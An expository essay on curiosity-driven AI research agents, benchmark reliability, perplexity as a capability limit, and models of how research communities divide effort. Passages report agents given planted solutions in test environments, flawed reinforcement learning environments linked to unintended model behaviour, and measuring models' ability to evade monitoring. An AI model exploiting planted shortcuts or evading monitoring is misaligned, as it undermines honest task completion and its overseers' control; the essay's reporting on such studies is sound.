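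Each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones, so the hypotheses form a tree. The program favours branches that have produced many surprises, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this search found 5–29% more hypotheses rated as surprising than rival methods did, including one that always followed the most surprising branch. The same language model provided these ratings, so the comparison shows only that the search is good at finding hypotheses the model rates as surprising.

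Human ratings of more than 500 hypotheses are better evidence. Hypotheses from the search guided by Bayesian surprise had an average human surprise rating of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the search was instead guided by the model's direct judgment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the average was 0.11, 0.15 or 0.21, respectively. The 0.67 may be slightly too high, since the averages for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the data were all lower, at 0.64, 0.66 and 0.62.

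People did not rate the surprising hypotheses as more interesting or useful. The average rating for interest was 0.73 with Bayesian surprise and 0.73 to 0.76 with the other rewards, and the ratings for usefulness were just as close. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. The raters may also have lacked the expertise or time to judge well. They had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific subject, but not necessarily in the subject of the data, and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

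### Surprises that teach nothing

Chance results, programming errors and faulty data are research's equivalent of the noisy TV, since they can surprise an observer without revealing anything about the world. Suppose a model predicts that 100 hypotheses are false, and 95 of them are. If the tests detect every true hypothesis but wrongly support 5% of the false ones, they produce about five real surprises and five false positives. If 99 of the 100 hypotheses are false, about five of the six surprises are false positives. A search for surprise therefore becomes more vulnerable to flukes as the model's predictions improve, unless the tests improve too.

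Faults in the data can be worse than flukes because they repeat. If a dataset records missing incomes as 999,999, many hypotheses about income will produce surprising results, and the search will keep returning to that branch. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 of AutoDiscovery's experiments by hand and judged that 98% of the programs correctly followed their plans. This suggests that programming errors were rare on the one dataset they checked, but a program that follows its plan can still analyse faulty data or find a chance pattern.

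The first version of AutoDiscovery could also earn reward for the same discovery several times. It asked for the model's initial belief about each hypothesis without showing the model earlier results, so closely related findings could each count as a surprise. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3. Human experts agreed that earlier results were relevant to 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. These findings may well have been true, but the system kept earning reward for them after most of the learning had stopped.

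When the researchers corrected the reward to measure surprise against the updated beliefs but changed nothing else, the system made about as many lasting discoveries as before. Changing how it chose hypotheses did help. The new version skipped hypotheses whose answers earlier results already suggested, removed duplicates, and preferred hypotheses least similar to their nearest predecessors, much as novelty search does. Together, these changes produced 30.6% more hypotheses that were still surprising given earlier results. Removing duplicates accounted for a good part of this gain, and the full method produced 13.4% more such hypotheses than a search that only removed duplicates.

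None of these changes can detect a fault in the data. Checking for one usually requires other data, as in a case that Ai2 (2026) reported in September. AutoDiscovery had found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors had long thought provoked little immune response. Researchers found the same pattern in a separate group of patients, and then saw immune cells around the tumours in tissue samples. The surprising finding had improved their predictions about patients outside the original dataset, which is what learning progress is meant to reward. But Ai2 develops AutoDiscovery and chose the example. Users had already generated over 46,000 hypotheses by late May, and one confirmed finding is weak evidence of how many others would hold up.

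### Varied sampling and curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-authored by Schmidhuber, argues that most current language-model agents try many different things without being curious about their environment. Making a model's output more random, or generating many answers and keeping the best, changes what the agent tries but not what it has learned about its surroundings. Some methods called curiosity reward a model for writing text to which it assigns low probability, but this measures only the model's own output.

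Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions from what it observes during the task.
- It chooses actions partly by where it expects to improve them.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once.

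Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to predict. AutoDiscovery has been judged to come closest to this, but people still choose its datasets, and it stores its results in a search tree without updating the model.

One objection is that a language model's predictions do improve as observations accumulate in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions, but not the other two. The disagreement is partly about what "curiosity" means, but the conditions can be tested. For example, a curious agent choosing between two actions of similar value for its task should prefer the more informative one.

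WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses about its environment, did better with prediction error as its reward than with learning progress, because learning progress was hard to estimate. This result counts against simply preferring learning progress as a reward.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) report experimental evidence that agents lack curiosity. They planted complete solutions in the environments of three sets of tasks and recorded whether agents came across them and then opened or ran them.

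| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent came across the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The AppWorld instructions explicitly described a command that would return the complete solution. This description appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts, and the model used the command in 0.5%.

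Some agents may not have used the solutions because their training discouraged cheating. That would not easily explain why agents on SWE-bench used the solutions less often when they also had a file-editing tool. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool use it in familiar ways and look around less. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. The models in the study date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

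Training on a narrow range of tasks made agents less curious. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solutions planted. The specialist solved 44.2% of the tasks in a single attempt, against 34.5% for the generalist, but used the planted solution less often, in 3.7% of attempts against 6.3%. With ten attempts per task, the generalist solved more, 69.0% against 65.8%, because the specialist's attempts were more alike.

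## Benchmarks as shared targets in machine learning

Engländer and colleagues found that training an agent on one set of tasks made it better at those tasks and less likely to explore. Machine learning researchers also compete on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks, which rank methods by their scores on the same task and dataset. Because a whole field shares a benchmark as its objective, a misleading one can misdirect thousands of researchers at once.

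### How a score steers a field

To make a benchmark, someone collects data, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them, and splits it in two. Researchers train their methods on one part and test them on the other, which should stay hidden during development so that a method can't succeed by memorizing answers. A single number, such as the percentage of photographs a method labels correctly, determines its rank. Researchers who beat the best score so far, known as the state of the art, have a good chance of publishing their work.

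*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes high benchmark scores as a form of scientific capital that researchers seek and others use to rank their contributions. Government funders brought benchmarking to machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s because they wanted to assess more accurately what their grants produced.

Publishing whatever beats the benchmark record resembles hill climbing. Other researchers build on the winning method, and a method that scores worse may get no further attention, even if it could have led to a better one. The resemblance is only partial, because researchers can also publish theory or keep working on an idea that scores below the record.

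Critics of benchmarks point to two harms. One is overfitting, in which researchers adapt their methods to a particular test and scores rise faster than real ability. The other is narrowing, in which the field pursues a smaller range of questions or methods. Either can occur without the other. For example, a field could have accurate scores and still neglect most worthwhile questions.

### New photographs for an old test

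ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the best-known benchmark in image recognition. Most researchers developed and tested their models on the same public "validation" set. After almost a decade of this, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked how much of the progress was real. The team gathered 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave the labellers the original instructions. They did the same with 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images.

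Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed, however, as these four ImageNet examples show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
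| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain a drop this large, because with 10,000 photographs it would usually shift a score by no more than about one point. Overfitting is also unlikely. The newest models came after the most tuning on the old test, so overfitting should have hurt them most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. On ImageNet, the relation was roughly

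new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

so models with original scores of 60% and 80% would get 46.4% and 68.6%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 22.2. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the original accuracies returned almost exactly.

The size of the loss depends partly on how one measures it. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while an older network's only about doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. But the ranking is the same on either measure, and researchers mainly use the ranking to choose methods. In this case, ten years of competition on one test selected better methods, even though the scores exaggerated how good they were. The experiment used photographs from the same source, so it doesn't test whether the best models on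 ImageNet are also the best on other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A ranking is less reliable when some competitors can choose which of their results count. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, avoids a fixed test set altogether. A user types any request, gets answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which in its simplest form gives the probability that a model with score a beats one with score b as

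1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the version with the highest score inflates results even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each measured score has a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average, whereas the score of a company that submits one version will be right on average. In practice the versions differ, so some of the top version's lead may be real.

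Companies also received very unequal amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained models with different shares of it. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model win on similar requests, but not whether the model improves at other tasks.

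Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and began the study after noticing that the site was showing its model less often than its rivals' models. That is a reason to check their interpretation, though the number of private versions doesn't depend on that interpretation. They propose that the site keep the leaderboard but publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

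Anyone could tune a model on ImageNet's public images, and the ranking of models held up. The Arena's problem is worse in one respect, because private testing and extra data help only some competitors and so can change who comes first.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch and colleagues looked for narrowing in the datasets that researchers use. They studied 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and facial recognition, from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning research. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the statistic economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

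G = [n/(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The factor n/(n − 1) corrects a bias in small samples. With this correction, G is 0.60 if researchers use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. The median G across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that G rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was slower in language research, and whether G rose or fell there depended somewhat on the statistical model.

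For most machine learning tasks, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks, but most papers still used the borrowed ones. The most popular datasets came from a few elite institutions.

Newer studies also find heavy use of a few datasets, but they don't track it over time. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of recordings for research on self-driving cars. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that a few datasets also dominate research on systems that recommend products or films, while many others are hardly ever reused. Both patterns make results in that field harder to interpret, because papers that share a dataset are all affected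 by its quirks and papers that use different datasets are hard to compare.

Research can remain varied even when a field uses fewer datasets. A hundred groups can test a hundred different ideas on the same photographs, and a field may converge on a dataset because it is the best available. To show that research has narrowed, one would have to look at the ideas being tested.

### Topics and hardware

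Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the diversity of AI research using the abstracts of preprints. They picked out the AI papers from a set of 1.84 million articles and used an algorithm to group words that tend to appear together into topics. They kept 557 topics after discarding generic ones. They then measured diversity in three ways: how evenly the papers were spread over the topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two.

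They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years even as the field grew, with about 60% of the AI papers in their collection appearing after 2018. Research involving private companies tended to cover a narrower range of topics than academic research and to have more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other methods, ethics and uses in health.

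The question mark in the title is appropriate because variety stopped growing but did not fall. In a field growing this fast, minor topics can attract more papers every year even as their share shrinks. Klinger and colleagues also did not measure the effect of benchmarks. They discuss several other forces that could reduce variety, including commercial incentives and the advantage a technology gains from being widely used. Companies may also keep some of their research secret, but the researchers expect this work to be more applied, so including it would, if anything, have lowered the diversity they measured.

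The available machines also influence which ideas survive. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning is the best-known example. Researchers had many of its key concepts by the 1980s but could use them on a large scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics chips developed for video games. Before then, neural networks would have scored poorly on a benchmark, since benchmarks can only measure how well a method works on existing machines.

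*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that chips suited to transformers, the networks behind most language models, speed up research on them but may also lead people to neglect alternatives. Text diffusion, for example, might prove better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it.

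Hooker's argument relies on historical cases that, like the stories about vacuum tubes, leave out the ideas that never succeeded, so it is hard to say how often the hardware lottery matters.

### What common tasks made possible

Neural networks also provide one of the best arguments for benchmarks. When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, most specialists in image recognition worked on other methods. They didn't have to trust its designers' judgement, because they could see from its score that it made far fewer mistakes. If the field had relied on senior researchers' opinions about what was promising, the switch to neural networks might have taken much longer.

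Koch and colleagues criticize how people use benchmarks but also list several advantages. Well-funded institutions pay to collect and label the data, so others can take part more cheaply. A single agreed measure lets researchers see quickly whether a new method improves on the old ones. The field can then rely less on slower ways of judging work, such as peer review and theory. Koch and colleagues credit these advantages with helping to turn machine learning into a "rapid discovery science".

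The statistician David Donoho made the fullest case for this way of working in a 2024 essay, *Data Science at the Singularity*. He argued that progress speeds up when researchers share their data, share their code and compete on common challenges, because anyone can then rerun a result and improve on it. On this view, researchers working on a common task must also state their claims in a form that others can test.

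Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on the science of benchmarks, emphasizes rankings. Exact scores often fail to carry over to new data, but the order of the models tends to hold up much better, as Recht and colleagues found. A reliable ranking is enough for researchers who mainly need to know which of two methods to build on.

This is a better defence against the charge of overfitting than against the charge that benchmarks narrow research. A reliable ranking of methods on ImageNet gives no information about problems that have no benchmark. Fast progress on the chosen tasks may even draw people away from those problems.

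### ARC-AGI-3 and the present pace

AI developers now reach the top of new benchmarks within months. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of game-like environments in which a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The score for each level compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, and the final score averages the results over all the environments.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores also rose on the benchmark's predecessor, which uses puzzles without interaction. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, which *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats as little more than noise, and Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

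Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. The score therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself, and here the choice of set-up also affects the ranking. It is also unclear how much of this fast rise comes from general improvement and how much from work aimed at this type of puzzle.

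ARC-AGI-3 shows that a fixed score can reward exploration, because a player that only repeats familiar moves will not discover the goal. But exploratory actions count against the player as much as any others, so the benchmark favours exploration that quickly leads to progress. A scientist who spends years on a question with no obvious use would do badly under such a rule.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

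Because benchmarks quickly stop being useful, some researchers want a measure that lasts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity on the company's behalf. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and we look up the probability it gives to "chocolate". We do this for every token (a word or part of a word), take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 25%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04.

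OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means they typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to pass each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

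In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper trend covers less than a year.

Loss misses much of what has improved in recent years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz also warns that models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of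 measurement.

In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's own index of general capability.

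| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan next objects that loss is easy to manipulate. Unlike competitors on a benchmark, a laboratory near a limit would want a worse score, and it could change its training to raise the loss without making the model less capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that contains the letter, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

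Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Like the worry about narrowing, this objection concerns how a shared measure steers research. It is a prediction, since no such limit exists yet.

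Ivanov's data suggest that companies could still improve their models if perplexity were capped. Among 19 open-weight models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds elsewhere, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap made other kinds of training the only way to improve.

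Even the connection between loss and ability over the past year is uncertain. The fall in OpenAI's loss sped up sharply, but two broad indices of capability show no similar acceleration. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

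Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's capability once all its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they don't allow the simple comparison that makes a benchmark useful.

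### Which harm has the better evidence

There is strong evidence that benchmark scores can mislead, though more because of selective reporting, unequal access and small differences between tests than because of the overfitting that people feared on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues checked the old scores against new photographs, and Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of selective reporting by running simulations and testing their own private model versions on the Arena.

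It is plausible that benchmarks narrow research, but the case rests mostly on argument. Researchers concentrated on fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, and the variety of AI topics stopped growing. But neither of the studies that found this compared a field with a dominant benchmark to a similar field without one, so they cannot show that benchmarks caused the change or that the field lost anything by it. Such a comparison would be difficult because there are no papers to count for research that was never done.

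## How research communities divide effort and agree too soon

Nobody can run a research field twice, with and without a dominant benchmark, so philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of research communities in which they can change one thing at a time. Many of these models concern the division of cognitive labour, which is how researchers spread themselves across competing approaches. They show that sensible researchers can still reach a premature consensus, agreeing on one approach before anyone has tested the alternatives enough. Researchers can now also observe whether large groups of AI agents do the same.

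### Backing the second-best approach

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses it. Only model-building could have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

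The community should have split because each extra person adds less to a method that already has plenty. In one version, Kitcher writes the chance that method i succeeds with n people as

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ × (1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the chance with unlimited people and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra effort. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that at most one of the methods can work. With N people in total, the community's chance of success is then highest when the number working on method 1 is

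n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and the chances are 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model building. The formula gives 11.7 for crystallography, so 12 chemists should use it and 8 should build models.

| Crystallography | Model-building | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |

Splitting researchers between methods doesn't always help. With only three chemists, the formula assigns all of them to crystallography, because neither method is close to having enough people.

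None of the eight model-builders has to believe that model-building is the better method. Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it, and argues that pursuing the weaker theory makes sense only for someone who thinks about what the community needs. He uses continental drift as a historical example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. But we remember du Toit because the continents do move. Kitcher's model is a better argument than this example because it also accounts for the chance of failure.

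### How credit spreads people out

Kitcher then replaces the high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. With all 20 chemists on crystallography, each has a 2.9% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model-building would have a 5.4% chance, so somebody switches, and others follow until nobody can gain by moving. In this example, that happens with 15 on crystallography and 5 on model-building, when everyone's chance is about 3.8%. The selfish community succeeds 76.0% of the time, close to the best possible result.

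The mechanism can fail when a method needs a critical mass of people. A chemist who switches to it alone achieves almost nothing, so nobody has a reason to go first, and a large community can get stuck on one method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can help because they can move a whole group at once.

Under the priority rule in science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defends the rule as a way of allocating researchers among programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A researcher who joins a crowded programme is unlikely to be first, and so has a reason to choose another.

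*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes findings can be replicated. The rule gives little or nothing to whoever comes second, so it discourages people from checking. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that the rule can put some scientists at a disadvantage because news of a discovery has to travel through the community. Kitcher's model avoids both problems by assuming that his chemists have a checkable target, so everyone can recognize a correct answer when it appears. The argument that credit divides labour well is therefore strongest for problems like formal proofs, and weaker where a first result may be wrong.

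### One unlucky result

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but in a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and extended in 2010, researchers have to find out. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the model using doctors who choose between an old drug, A, which they know works half the time, and a new one, B. In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug they currently think is better, then updates their estimate of B using their own results and those of any colleagues they are in touch with. Prescribing A produces no evidence about B, so if all the doctors give up on B, they will never get new evidence that could change their minds.

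The 2010 version represents an agent's opinion of B as a Beta(a, b) distribution, as AutoDiscovery does for a language model's beliefs. The agent uses the mean as its estimate, and adds each success to a and each failure to b. Suppose four agents start with Beta(2, 1), which gives an estimate of 2/(2 + 1), or 0.667, so all of them try B ten times. One is unlucky and has 1 success, while the others have 6 each.

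If all four share their results, each sees 19 successes in 40 trials. Their estimate becomes (2 + 19)/(3 + 40) = 21/43, or 0.488. This is below one half, so all four abandon B permanently, even if it is the better drug.

Now suppose the agents form a ring, in which each sees only its own results and those of two neighbours.

| Agent | Results it sees | New estimate of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
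| The unlucky one | 13 successes in 30 | 15/33 = 0.455 | A |
| Each of its two neighbours | 13 successes in 30 | 15/33 = 0.455 | A |
| The one opposite | 18 successes in 30 | 20/33 = 0.606 | B |

Three of the four agents still drop B, with lower estimates than in the fully connected group. But the fourth keeps trying B, and its neighbours can see the results. If it keeps getting 6 successes in 10, the neighbours' estimate rises to 0.488 after one more round and 0.509 after two, and they return to B. If they also get 6 in 10, the unlucky agent returns to B a round later.

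Zollman simulated rings, wheels and fully connected groups of three to ten agents, as well as every possible network of six. Agents with more connections agreed sooner but were more often wrong. He thinks a community needs *transient diversity*, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to prevent it from rejecting an approach too hastily but not so long that nobody ever agrees. Limited communication or strong initial opinions can provide this, but combining the two makes the variety last too long, and the community does worse than with either alone.

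### When less communication helps

If B works 60% of the time, the unlucky result in the example, at most one success in ten trials, would occur in only about one in 600 batches. Misleading results were common in Zollman's simulations because the two methods were almost equal, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. Even with 1,000 trials per batch, the better method succeeds less than half the time in about 46% of batches.

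Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared when B succeeded 52.5% of the time or more. Smaller batches increased the advantage, and larger communities reduced it. With 100 agents and B succeeding 50.1% of the time, the fully connected group settled on B in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring did so in every run but took 1,977 rounds, a delay few communities would accept to avoid an error rate of less than 1%.

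The recommendation to share less is also odd, since it applies just when good data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some researchers keep testing the approach that looks worse, or require more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Both remedies let everyone use all the evidence. In a related 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes tried the method they thought was worse. When they did so often enough, the fully connected group outperformed the ring.

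In all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a community needs some temporary variety, though not all of them show an advantage for sparse networks. However, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community varied can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

### What happened with ulcers

Zollman's historical example was research on peptic ulcers. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant bacteria. On the usual account, doctors then dropped the bacterial explanation and concentrated on stomach acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori* in the 1980s. Zollman argued that if fewer people had read or believed Palmer's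 study, some would have kept looking for bacteria.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether there was a variety of research for Palmer to end. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. The word "acid" appeared in 145 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Most researchers had apparently lost interest in bacteria well before 1954. Earlier work had blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers could not replicate it. Surgeons had some success with an operation that reduced acid, and many doctors blamed stress.

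The search covers a single decade and a single language, so researchers may have abandoned the bacterial theory prematurely at an earlier date. But Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another case in which too much communication led researchers to abandon a good theory. They point out that a widely read mistake is also more likely to reach someone who can spot it. Two researchers had warned about the staining problem before Palmer published, and Palmer cited their paper.

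Even the traditional story fits Zollman's model badly. In his simulations, bad luck causes the error and enough data will correct it, but Palmer's method would have produced the same error no matter how many stomachs he examined.

### Mavericks and followers

A research topic usually offers more than two approaches. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represent a topic as a grid in which each square is one approach, a particular combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The height of a square is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Simulated scientists start at random points on the flat, unimportant parts of the grid and can't see the hills.

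Scientists in the control group are hill climbers who ignore everyone else. They step forward, continue if the new square is higher, and go back and choose a new direction if it is lower. If both squares are equally high, they have a 2% chance of stepping in a random direction. Followers prefer approaches that others have already tried, while mavericks avoid them.

Weisberg and Muldoon reported that communities of followers did worse than the control group, while communities of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a community of followers made the followers more productive. They concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields. This looks like good support for novelty search, since mavericks do better by going where others have not been.

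In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson traced these conclusions to errors in the original work. They argued that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from dividing the labour. Extending the model to more complicated landscapes also left them sceptical that learning from others helps much in those settings. The case for mavericks therefore depends on the landscape, as the success of novelty search depends on the maze.

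Huang shows in *Landscapes and Bandits* that landscape models and two-method models like Zollman's fit into one framework. In the combined model, demographic diversity helps most when group members all approach problems the same way and helps less as their approaches become more varied, so one kind of diversity can partly substitute for the other.

### A society of 936 AI scientists

In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released *A Society of AI Scientists* on the preprint site alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories had run 936 agents that shared a preprint server and chat rooms. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), people chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents used Anthropic's Claude models. Together, the agents produced 936 studies, most of them experiments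 on small language models that anyone could check by running the code.

The researchers matched 202 of these studies with human-written preprints from the same months, removed the authors' names, and had two Gemini models rate both sets on a ten-point scale.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
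| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers. The novelty gap is small, and the raters are a weakness of the study. The researchers also tested 21 set-ups in which a language model judged papers from their text alone, and all 21 failed a simple check with scrambled text.

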